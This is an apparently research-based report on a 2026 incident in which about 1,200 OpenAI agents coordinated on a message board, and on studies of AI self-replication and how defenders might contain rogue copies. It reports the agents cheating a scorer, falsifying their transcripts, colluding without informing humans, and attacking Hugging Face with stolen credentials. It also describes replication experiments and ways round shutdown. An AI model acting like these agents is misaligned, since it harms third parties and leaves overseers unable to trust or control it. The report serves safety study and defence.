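Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, searched for the agents that had written them, and found the likely author of all but one. The transcripts therefore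 cover almost every agent that used the board, though many of them have gaps. They largely leave out agents that never found the board.

Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of model time. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents reading the transcripts lied in their analysis, but could not rule it out. Some of the July agents had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts. METR's counts are therefore estimates, and it warns that its anecdotes may make the July agents seem better coordinated and less deceptive than they were.

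### Who joined and who gave the orders

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. Even if the total was only 20,000, that is 6%. Most of the others probably never found the board, since agents usually discovered it while looking for a way to cheat on an exercise they couldn't solve. Those that found it tended to join in quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

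METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have soon stopped. At first only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. The others that joined did so within hours, once one agent had shown that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

The 6% is a rough upper estimate of the share of agents that a forbidden project drew from a large population busy with other work. The 90% suggests that few agents hold back once they are in touch with others already taking part. OpenAI would therefore have gained much more from keeping the agents apart than from relying on them to hold back.

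The agent that inherited the founder's notes on 9 July became the main organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that began with one of these assignments. The organiser divided the effort among three projects: replacing the software that agents had to break into with an easier version, falsifying the record of their work, and interfering with the scorer.

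The organiser's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so the group could evidently change leaders. But nobody can tell how much the leaders mattered, because so many ordinary members stopped along with them on 12 July.

The agents also invented rules for sharing things. A message marked HOLD asked others to wait, a VETO blocked a plan, and some shared files and machines had an owner that decided who could use them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. In one team, only one agent was supposed to write to a shared store. When a file vanished and that agent didn't answer, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, waited for objections and uploaded a backup. The absent agent later returned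 and thanked the teammate.

Being copies probably made this easier. METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. Agents also had the same ideas independently. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which no other agent used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, reinvented mailboxes, and this time the idea spread.

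### What agents gave up for each other

Several projects needed agents to volunteer for work that would not benefit them. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see how the scorer responded. It could leave a small program behind to report to the board, but a mistake in that program might spoil the agent's submission. Other agents tried to crash the software they were supposed to break into, so that an easier version might load in its place. If that failed, they could not complete their exercise.

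One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for such an experiment. It first objected that it would forfeit its own chance, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, called KAM1196A, promised to crash its software, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. METR is not certain that it went through with the crash.

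Both agents believed they had probably already failed, because they had seen an answer the group had worked out illegitimately and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. An agent called 49903 still hoped to pass, and it behaved differently. It had invented the reporting programs and planned to use one to test a new way of cheating, but it backed out minutes before submitting because it thought the test had more than a 10% chance of ruining its run and would tell the others little.

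These cases fit an agent that cares mainly about its own exercise and a little about everyone else's. Such an agent makes sacrifices when it has almost nothing to lose, so it would be less willing to volunteer if it came to believe it could still pass. METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment also supports this, since 97 gave learning about the scorer as a reason and only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Still, the agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and METR noticed no free-riding.

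The agents' reasoning is full of words such as "peers" and "altruistic", but they don't show what caused the behaviour. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes a similar dispute about an earlier study, in which apparent loyalty between models may have been a statistical imitation of human behaviour. Imitated loyalty would be just as much of a problem for defenders while it lasted.

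Training is a likely cause. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It thinks practice with an official collaboration tool led models to use improvised channels as well. A forum post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, suggests that agents could learn to sacrifice themselves if a whole team shared one reward in training. A commenter objected that companies usually reward a model for its own answer. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from METR's report, so outsiders can't settle this.

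### Lost work and an imaginary check

The cooperation often broke down. One agent found that somebody had changed its files despite a hold, so a job it had prepared would run the wrong thing. Another noted that many agents were ignoring a hold and had probably overloaded a queue. An agent with a risky plan gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and took their silence as consent. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off something neither had intended.

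Some experiments disabled agents. One agent agreed to try crashing its own machine and promised to report back, but never did. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, apparently because of an experiment they had tried.

The agents also acted on wrong theories. They had noticed that their machines sometimes restarted, and they hoped to exploit the restarts. Some at first blamed a shortage of memory, until others reported restarts without one. Then an agent announced that restarts came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one, which didn't come on time. About two days later, another agent made a similar forecast, which was also wrong, and persuaded others to rush their plans.

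The agents' biggest mistake was believing that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They concluded this from the published paper on the test, but OpenAI had not included that check. Within four hours of the first message on the board, agents had a method for working out the correct answer to any exercise and had confirmed it on a real one. They could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead they spent days on ways to get round the check, and attacked another company for clues about it.

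METR finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. But it thinks the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with far more time. For example, many of the experiments on the scorer would have been useless to an agent working alone.

### From separate exercises to one aim

The July agents came to share an aim largely because so many of them had exercises they couldn't solve. By OpenAI's figures, an exercise that none of its models had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. A few agents with solvable exercises also took part, and one of them helped the group confirm its method for working out answers.

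Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This makes sense because a persistent agent can try the permitted approaches first and turn to forbidden ones once it runs out of those. Researchers who test agents only on short tasks could easily miss this behaviour.

Instructions matter too. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software from its products cut break-ins 100-fold. If they had cut participation in the attack by as much, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700. This is only an illustration, because an agent that behaves well under such instructions might behave worse after finding a busy message board.

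OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their exercises. METR analyzed the 100 recruits and found that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The agents could already work out the answers, which fits METR's account better. But the two motives overlapped a lot, since 89 of the 100 mentioned solutions or transcripts. METR also did not have time to check these labels carefully.

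The disagreement matters because the agents' goal determines what would have ended the attack. If they were trying to get solutions, they would have had no reason to continue once they had them, but if they were trying to get past the scorer, they would have continued until they understood it or someone told them the check did not exist.

### Twelve hundred agents and no informer

None of the 1,200 agents warned a human, and METR's search found between three and six that even considered it. People who doubt that a large conspiracy can stay secret often point to the number of members. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of warning a human, the chance that none would was about 6 in a million.

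One possible explanation is that the chance was lower than 1%. If it was 0.1%, all 1,200 independent agents would stay silent about 30% of the time, so the July result would not be surprising.

Another explanation is that the agents did not decide independently, because nearly all of them had the same weights. Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing a model whose copies each warn somebody 10% of the time, and a 90% chance of producing one whose copies never do. Before anyone knows which model they have, each copy still has a 1% chance of giving a warning. But the chance that 1,200 copies all stay silent is now about 90%, because it depends almost entirely on which model the company trained.

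About 95% of the agents in the July attack ran one model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Behaviour tends to be correlated among agents running the same model, so the incident is closer to a test of two dispositions than of 1,200. The agents' silence is therefore much weaker evidence about AI agents in general than 1,200 separate refusals would be. It doesn't show that no model's agents will ever inform on each other, but a large population is not a reason to count on an informer.

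The agents also influenced each other. One that knew the attack was outside its task reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Defenders can reduce this kind of correlation by isolating copies from each other, but isolated copies would still share the same weights.

The 1,200 agents were not a random sample either. Most found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and agents more inclined to report misconduct may never have seen it.

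They also lacked an obvious way to report anything. According to METR's analysis, some of the agents that considered alerting a human decided it was not their task. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one, although other agents on the board were getting into another company's servers. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, and one called there for urgent containment after it found a private key. A simple reporting tool might have helped, because OpenAI would have had a direct warning from inside the group if even one of the three to six had used it.

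A few agents did object in other ways. One refused to join the attack because it judged it malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked obeyed.

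So the group did contain dissenters. But when one agent in 700 stays out of an attack, the other 699 carry on.

### Mistakes that every copy shares

Correlated behaviour can also help defenders. The July agents accepted the imaginary check partly because they drew the same conclusion from the same paper. In a more varied group, one agent might have argued more strongly for submitting the answer anyway, although that agent could not easily have told the others whether the attempt worked.

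If defenders have the weights, they can also run a copy in a closed environment and see what attracts or confuses it. A false password that tempts one copy will probably tempt many others. OpenAI plans to add similar traps to its research network. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that even models from different companies make similar errors and are vulnerable to some of the same attacks, so a trick could work on more than one model.

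Another weakness the agents shared was that they took orders from strangers. Until 13 July, nothing on the board proved who had written a message, so a defender with access could have posted false holds. The accidental impersonation that morning exposed the problem. Within about an hour several agents were adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, and at least 19 did so that day. This did not entirely remove the weakness, because at least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

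Defenders might get to use a trick only once before the copies tell each other about it. The defenders' own agents might also fall for the trick if they run on the same model. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels. That should make it harder for one agent to recruit another, but it would also make it harder for defenders to mislead them.

### Should identical reasoners cooperate?

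An older theoretical reason to expect copies to work together comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents must each choose, without communicating, whether to help the other. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each agent scores higher by refusing to help, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both help than if neither does.

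Now suppose the two agents are exact copies with the same information. They will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, and helping looks better. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking superrationality. It holds under evidential decision theory, where an agent's choice counts as evidence about what similar agents will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

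Most copies will not know exactly the same things. Let p be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice, and suppose it otherwise refuses to help. Helping then earns 3p points on average and refusing earns 1, so helping is better when p is above one third. But if the other agent otherwise does the opposite, helping still earns 3p while refusing earns p + 5(1 − p), so helping is better only when p is above five sevenths, or about 71%. How similar the agents must be to cooperate therefore depends a lot on what each expects from a partner that doesn't match it.

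Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason like this. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always refused to cooperate. Six of the nine never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

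Some models didn't cooperate even when told that the two agents were completely alike. GPT 5.4 mini refused to help at every level of similarity, often treating the other agent's decision as something it could not affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped 70% of the time when told that the similarity was 80%, but never when told it was 100%.

When models did help, they cited mainly their own benefit in their reasoning and hardly ever the welfare of both players. They were also easy to influence. Some cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated that model as very similar to them. Models that are not copies can therefore cooperate as if they were, and defenders might be able to make real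 copies doubt how alike they are.

The experiment is limited evidence about a dangerous population because it used short games with invented rewards, and the researchers told the models how similar they were. In the reasoning that METR published, the July agents usually appealed to their peers or to the poor prospects of their own exercise, not to the argument from similarity. But this argument may become more important. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found its more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

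Large groups are a harder case for the theory. Kundu and colleagues prove that if every pair of agents has similarity b, a group of n agents that reason this way falls short of the best shared outcome by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between the best and worst payoffs. At a similarity of 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1% for two agents, but the limit rises above 99.999% for 1,200 agents, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula gives a worst case, and the paper proves a better result for games that meet a further condition. Real copies could also do better because their choices may all match at once, whereas the formula treats each match as a separate chance.

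The argument also applies only where copies have separate interests. Copies that share an agent-neutral aim, of the form "this outcome should happen", would face no such dilemma, though they could still fail because of bad information or poor coordination.

### When more agents do worse

In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues, cooperation became much harder when a game had more than two players. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that groups playing repeated economic games cooperated less and earned less when they included more reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Paliskara and colleagues saw some teams stall as they grew.

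*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold difference between models in how much they cooperate. It also reports that the company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Studying one company's agents may therefore not help a defender predict how another's will behave. Nobody has yet tested whether a company's models keep these tendencies from one generation to the next.

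*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation, played generously or displayed positive emotions. Copies that learned to distrust some members of their group might therefore cooperate less. But these games are only a rough guide to a case like July's, because their players gain by exploiting each other, whereas most of the July agents wanted the same information and would lose little by sharing it.

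A group's task probably matters at least as much as whether its members want to cooperate. Suppose 700 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system on a given day. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and that agent can then tell the rest. Copies will do somewhat worse if they keep trying the same things, but large numbers still help. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one agent found working credentials on 10 July and a way to read files the next morning, and hundreds of others then built on its work.

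If each of the 700 instead has a 1% chance of breaking something they all depend on, the chance that at least one does is also 99.9%. The July agents overwrote shared files and crowded the same routes into other systems. Their board filled with so many entries that one agent invented mailboxes to cope. Owners and holds reduced the damage, but only among agents that obeyed them. Keeping hidden servers running for months would involve much more shared work than finding a way in, so having many copies could be a handicap for that task.

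## Could the copies survive on machines their developer does not control?

To survive outside their developer's machines, the copies have to find other chips and start new copies at least as fast as defenders shut down old ones. Researchers have tested parts of this, but only on machines they controlled.

### From stolen weights to a growing population

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a November 2024 post for METR, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe AI agents that would obtain their own weights, earn money, use it to acquire compute, run more copies and avoid shutdown while their population grew. The growth would sustain itself because each new copy can earn money to run the next.

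METR gave this danger lower priority than some others. The main reason seems to be that a model would have to be misaligned, escape, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and it would be stopped if any one of these conditions failed. *Resource acquisition*, a page on a website about AI and democratic governance, attributes this reasoning to METR's 2024 post and its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way.

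Meeting one of those four conditions probably makes the others easier to meet. A model good enough at hacking to escape is likely to be good at finding more machines too, and one that can earn money can pay people to help with whatever it can't do. So if each condition had an even chance, the chance of all four holding would probably be higher than the roughly 6% it would be if they were independent.

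Some of the conditions have also become easier to meet since 2024. Open-weight models have improved, and copies of them don't have to escape from anyone. Agents have become much better at hacking. In July 2026, hundreds of them cooperated for days without permission.

METR has studied rogue deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that a motive for them may come from training, which rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. An agent might want extra compute just to do that better. The same motive could lead it to look for compute outside the company, but it would have less reason to leave while the company was paying for the chips.

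### Testing the parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into four abilities: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running there beyond human control. Its 86 tasks range from opening an account with a cloud provider to managing a network of machines.

In their paper on these tests, Black, Stickland and colleagues grouped the tasks into 20 families. In 15 of them, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Counting only the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 families. Ten attempts is generous for some of these tasks. A bank that catches a false identity document may not let the same customer try again, and a developer that catches a model copying its weights will probably shut it down.

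The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They failed every version of the identity check that banks use, so they would probably have needed human helpers to open ordinary accounts. They also had trouble getting model weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would keep running. Some failures may understate the models' abilities, because a few models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue.

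The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success on the institute's replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but reports no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The abilities that matter most for survival are starting copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still much worse at these than at getting money and compute, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

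The institute tested each ability separately and used simulated payment and cloud services where it could. It treats failing the tests as evidence that a model can't replicate, but doesn't treat passing them as proof that it can. An agent that passes every test might still fail when it has to complete all the steps in sequence while somebody is looking for it.

### Copying without an order to copy

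Whether agents would copy themselves without being told to is a separate question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied it at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They ran 21 models ten times each in two situations on an isolated cluster.

In one situation, an agent running an overloaded service had to bring the load back to a healthy level, which it could do by starting more copies of the service. Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies over its ten runs and never more than it needed. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, started 66, exceeding what it needed in every run.

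In the other situation, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 started more copies than necessary in nine of ten runs. In four, it also set up a separate installation that the automatic process was not shutting down.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That is a strong description, because the researchers had told the agents to keep a service running and had given them the standard command for adding copies. A human engineer might well have done the same. The weights of the closed models, such as Claude, also stayed on their developers' servers throughout. When Claude Sonnet 4 "replicated", it started more copies of a program that sent requests to Claude.

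The first situation became more worrying when Zhang and colleagues added an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. The paper's results show Claude Sonnet 4 still adding copies in all ten runs, although its text says the Claude models complied perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did stop adding copies altogether, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model, added them in two runs instead of nine.

When the researchers also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini added copies in three of ten runs, up from two. They interpret the increase as self-preservation overriding a rule, but one extra run could easily be chance.

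This study provides little evidence about survival, because the agents did not have to earn money or get past a company's defences, and the researchers could delete every copy at any time.

### From one hacked computer to the next

The most recent of these experiments, *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (May 2026), combined several of the steps. The safety group Palisade Research told agents to copy themselves onto other computers. It told them which computers to attack, but they had to find the weaknesses themselves. After breaking in, an agent had to copy a model's weights to the new machine and start a working copy with the same instructions. That copy could then attack another machine.

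Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. GPT-5.4 also reached 33%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%. The best rate a year earlier was 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. In one run, a Qwen agent left working copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each successful jump took about 50 minutes. Shutting down one infected computer is not enough if working copies already exist elsewhere, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

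Claude has no access to its own weights, so Palisade had it install Qwen instead, and the 81% figure therefore does not show that Claude can spread this way. Qwen would have to make the next jump, and it succeeded a third of the time at best. An escaped Claude could keep its own success rate only if it had stolen its weights from Anthropic or could keep sending requests to Anthropic's servers.

In Palisade's public simulator, Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy to hack as the test machines, and Palisade describes the result as an upper limit. Real agents would have to find vulnerable machines that also had powerful enough chips.

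In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert not involved in Palisade's tests, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". Palisade had planted the weaknesses, and O'Reilly thought even moderate monitoring would make the results look far less frightening. Sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be especially conspicuous. At a gigabit per second, each transfer would take about 13 minutes, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than two hours.

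Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The July attack partly supports his view, since nobody at Hugging Face had planted weaknesses for the agents to find. But those agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. To survive elsewhere, a copy would have to do more than break in, and nobody has published a test of how long copies last once people try to remove them.

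Outside experts worry more about criminals who use agents to automate familiar hacking techniques, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. A criminal who wants copies to spread could also supply some of what the agents lack by telling them to spread, passing the identity checks and paying the first bills.

### How quickly defenders have to work

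Suppose N copies are running, each starts new copies at a rate of b a day, and defenders remove them at a rate of d a day. Then:

dN/dt = (b − d)N

A population that starts with N₀ copies has N₀e^((b − d)t) copies after t days. It grows if b is greater than d and shrinks if b is smaller.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose the copies would double every 5 days if nobody interfered, so b is 0.139 a day. If a copy lasts 10 days on average, d is 0.1 a day and the population still grows, doubling every 18 days. If defenders cut that average to 4 days, d is 0.25 and the population halves about every 6 days, so 1,000 copies would take about 62 days to fall to one.

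A copy takes 1/b, or 7.2 days, on average to make another, so the population shrinks if the average copy lasts less than that. Defenders can therefore miss many copies for weeks and still shrink the population, if the average stays below 7.2 days.

Defenders have much less time when the copies multiply faster. Palisade's simulated population grows from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. To stop that growth, defenders would have to remove each copy within an average of 76 minutes of its creation. Few organisations work that fast, though a real population is unlikely to find so many easy targets.

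A very small population may die out by chance even when copies are made faster than they are removed. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the probability that a single copy's line eventually dies out is d/b, or 72% for copies that last 10 days on average. If ten copies escape, the probability that all their lines die out falls to about 4%. So it matters a lot whether defenders catch an escape at the first copy or the tenth.

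The simple model also assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 copies last 4 days on average, while the other 100 are better hidden and last 10 days, and that each new copy is as well hidden as the one that started it. After three weeks the total falls to about 310, and defenders might reasonably think they are winning. But nearly three quarters of the remaining copies are the better-hidden ones, and by day 60 the total is back to 1,000.

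### Late discovery, money and chips

All these calculations begin when defenders start removing copies. If one copy goes unnoticed for 30 days and the population doubles every 5 days, there will be 64 copies. If defenders then remove each copy after an average of 4 days, each day of delay adds about a day and a quarter to the clean-up. A 9-day delay, as in July, would let the population grow to about 3.5 times its size.

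The need to earn money could slow the copies from the start. Suppose a copy needs one chip that rents for $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and setting up a new copy costs $300. To make 0.139 new copies a day, each copy has to save about $42 a day on top of its rent, so it must earn about $90 a day. If banks and payment companies halved that income to about $45, it would no longer cover the rent, and the population would shrink even if nobody had located any of the machines. This would not work against copies that steal their compute, though the theft gives the machines' owners a reason to look for the copies.

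Copies also run out of suitable machines. If the machines within reach can run K copies, a common way to include the limit is to multiply the copying rate by the share that is still free:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

The population then levels off at K(1 − d/b), where K is the number of machines the copies can get into. With copies that last 10 days on average, that is 28% of K, so access to 10,000 suitable machines would support about 2,800 copies. K is presumably far smaller than the number of copies the world's chips could run, and defenders can reduce it before any copy escapes by fixing security weaknesses and checking who rents chips.

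### What worms and botnets suggest

Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades. Criminals assemble botnets, which are networks of infected computers that they control remotely. Both are useful comparisons because people have repeatedly tried to remove them from machines around the world.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had issued a fix the month before. Security companies and internet authorities formed a working group and blocked the web addresses the worm contacted for instructions, which made it much harder for its makers to use the infected computers. But the worm stayed on many of them for years because their owners never removed it.

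In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. The infected computers then connected to police servers, which sent them an update that removed Emotet in April. This was close to the best case for a takedown, because the police could use the botnet's own controls to clean it up. But Emotet returned in November, when another botnet began installing it.

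Agents would differ from these programs in ways that help both the agents and the people trying to stop them. A botnet is mostly harmless once its orders are cut off, but an agent can keep deciding for itself what to do. An agent might also notice that a takedown had begun and change its plans. If the agents have no central controller, there may be no equivalent of Emotet's servers for the police to take over.

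On the other hand, Conficker could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, including an old office machine that nobody checked. A capable model needs expensive chips that use a lot of power and that somebody usually wants for other work, so their owner is much more likely to notice a slowdown or a higher electricity bill. This advantage for defenders shrinks as smaller models become more capable, and Qwen3.6-27B already needs only one chip.

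### Who can cut off which copies

An agent can copy itself to a rented server without taking its model. Its instructions and notes may fit in a few small text files, and the program that runs it may be free to download. From the new server, it can keep sending requests to a commercial model. This is much easier than stealing the model's weights, but the agent then depends on the company that runs the model.

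| How the copies run | Who can stop them | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| They send requests to a commercial model | The company that runs the model | Telling them from customers' agents |
| They run an open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud provider | Knowing what a customer is running |
| They run an open-weight or stolen model on hacked machines | Each machine's owner | Noticing that they are there |

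A company that runs a commercial model could close the copies' accounts without knowing where the copies were running, but it would first have to identify those accounts. That may be hard if the copies behave like ordinary business software, because many customers also run agents day and night.

With an open-weight model, defenders have to go to whoever controls the machines, and if the copies are spread over ten cloud providers, each may have to decide separately. The providers may also be in countries whose governments don't cooperate.

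Copies could use a strong commercial model while they can and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Closing their accounts with the commercial provider would then make them less capable but wouldn't stop them. It would still help, because they would probably earn less and make more mistakes. It would help less if the open-weight model were nearly as good, and The Decoder reports that Palisade expects open-weight models to catch up soon in hacking ability.

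### Three drastic options

If the copies had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures that affect everybody's computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a global internet shutdown and AI tools that attack the rogue AI. It assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance and threatens either humanity or the continuity of the US government. It covers only measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

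A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them to let the atmosphere recover.

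The damage from the pulses is also uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the attack might wreck the electricity grid while leaving many of the chips intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option.

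An internet shutdown might keep copies from spreading and coordinating. One approach is to withdraw the routes that networks use to reach each other, but that would need the cooperation of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses is more tractable, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

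Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but a good deal would still get through by other routes.

In the growth model, an internet shutdown reduces the copying rate but does not directly remove copies already running. It may even slow their removal, because defenders would have to reach each other and find the copies without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks and water systems.

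The third option is to release specialised AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread quickly and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete copies. These tools seem more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. The defenders' AI could have exclusive use of whole data centres, while the rogue copies would have to run on whatever chips they could get. But limits strict enough to keep the defenders' AI under human control might make it too weak to win, and without those limits it could become a second rogue population.

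Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against a population of copies that has spread worldwide, so prevention is very important. The prospects are less discouraging before the copies have spread that far. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which it notes would often be better when defenders can identify specific targets. Mistakes with local measures would also do far less harm. Vermeer recommends that governments plan with partners before a crisis so that they can respond in many places at once without resorting to any of the three global measures.

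### Making a shutdown survivable

Even a successful shutdown may not last. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which cuts copies off from resources such as networks and power, from neutralisation, which removes the remaining copies. If people restore the networks before neutralisation is complete, they may have to contain the copies again. Hostile copies might leave their weights dormant on many ordinary devices, ready to run again when restrictions ease.

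Replacing the affected hardware or leaving it disconnected indefinitely would be the surest remedy, but Gruetzemacher doubts anybody would choose this unless the damage had already been close to existential. Hidden copies would probably stay quiet in the meantime, and each week without incident would make reconnecting more tempting.

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to accidents with circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. For hostile AI, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have checked that the threat is gone. The mildest affect at most one data centre, the next can shut down cloud regions or networks, and the most severe cut off electricity over wide areas.

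The next step up from the mildest measures is probably much more drastic. A population that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so the authorities could quickly go from closing a building to disrupting a country's networks. Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure only when the incident does about as much harm as the measure would. This is sensible when harm stays constant, but it could be a bad rule for a growing population, which may do almost no harm in its first weeks. Waiting for the damage to mount would give the copies time to multiply.

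Preparation can make this choice less painful. Some of Gruetzemacher's proposals are meant to let people shut down power stations and robots however capable the AI is. Large power stations would keep a physical off switch that no cyberattack could bypass, and autonomous robots would stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from human-controlled systems. An AI could still persuade somebody to switch the power back on.

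Other proposals aim to keep people alive during a shutdown, with plans for food, medicine and backup power. These would make leaders more willing to act early, since they would have less reason to fear that the shutdown would kill more people than the AI would. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from trying to take over. That would work only on an AI that expects to lose something by failing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway might take the risk.

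Gruetzemacher considers such measures politically easier than slowing AI development. That is plausible for food and medicine, which are also useful in a war or a pandemic, but less so for robots, because every manufacturer would have to build in the authorisation system and keep it secure. The paper says it is unclear which organisations could manage work on this scale.

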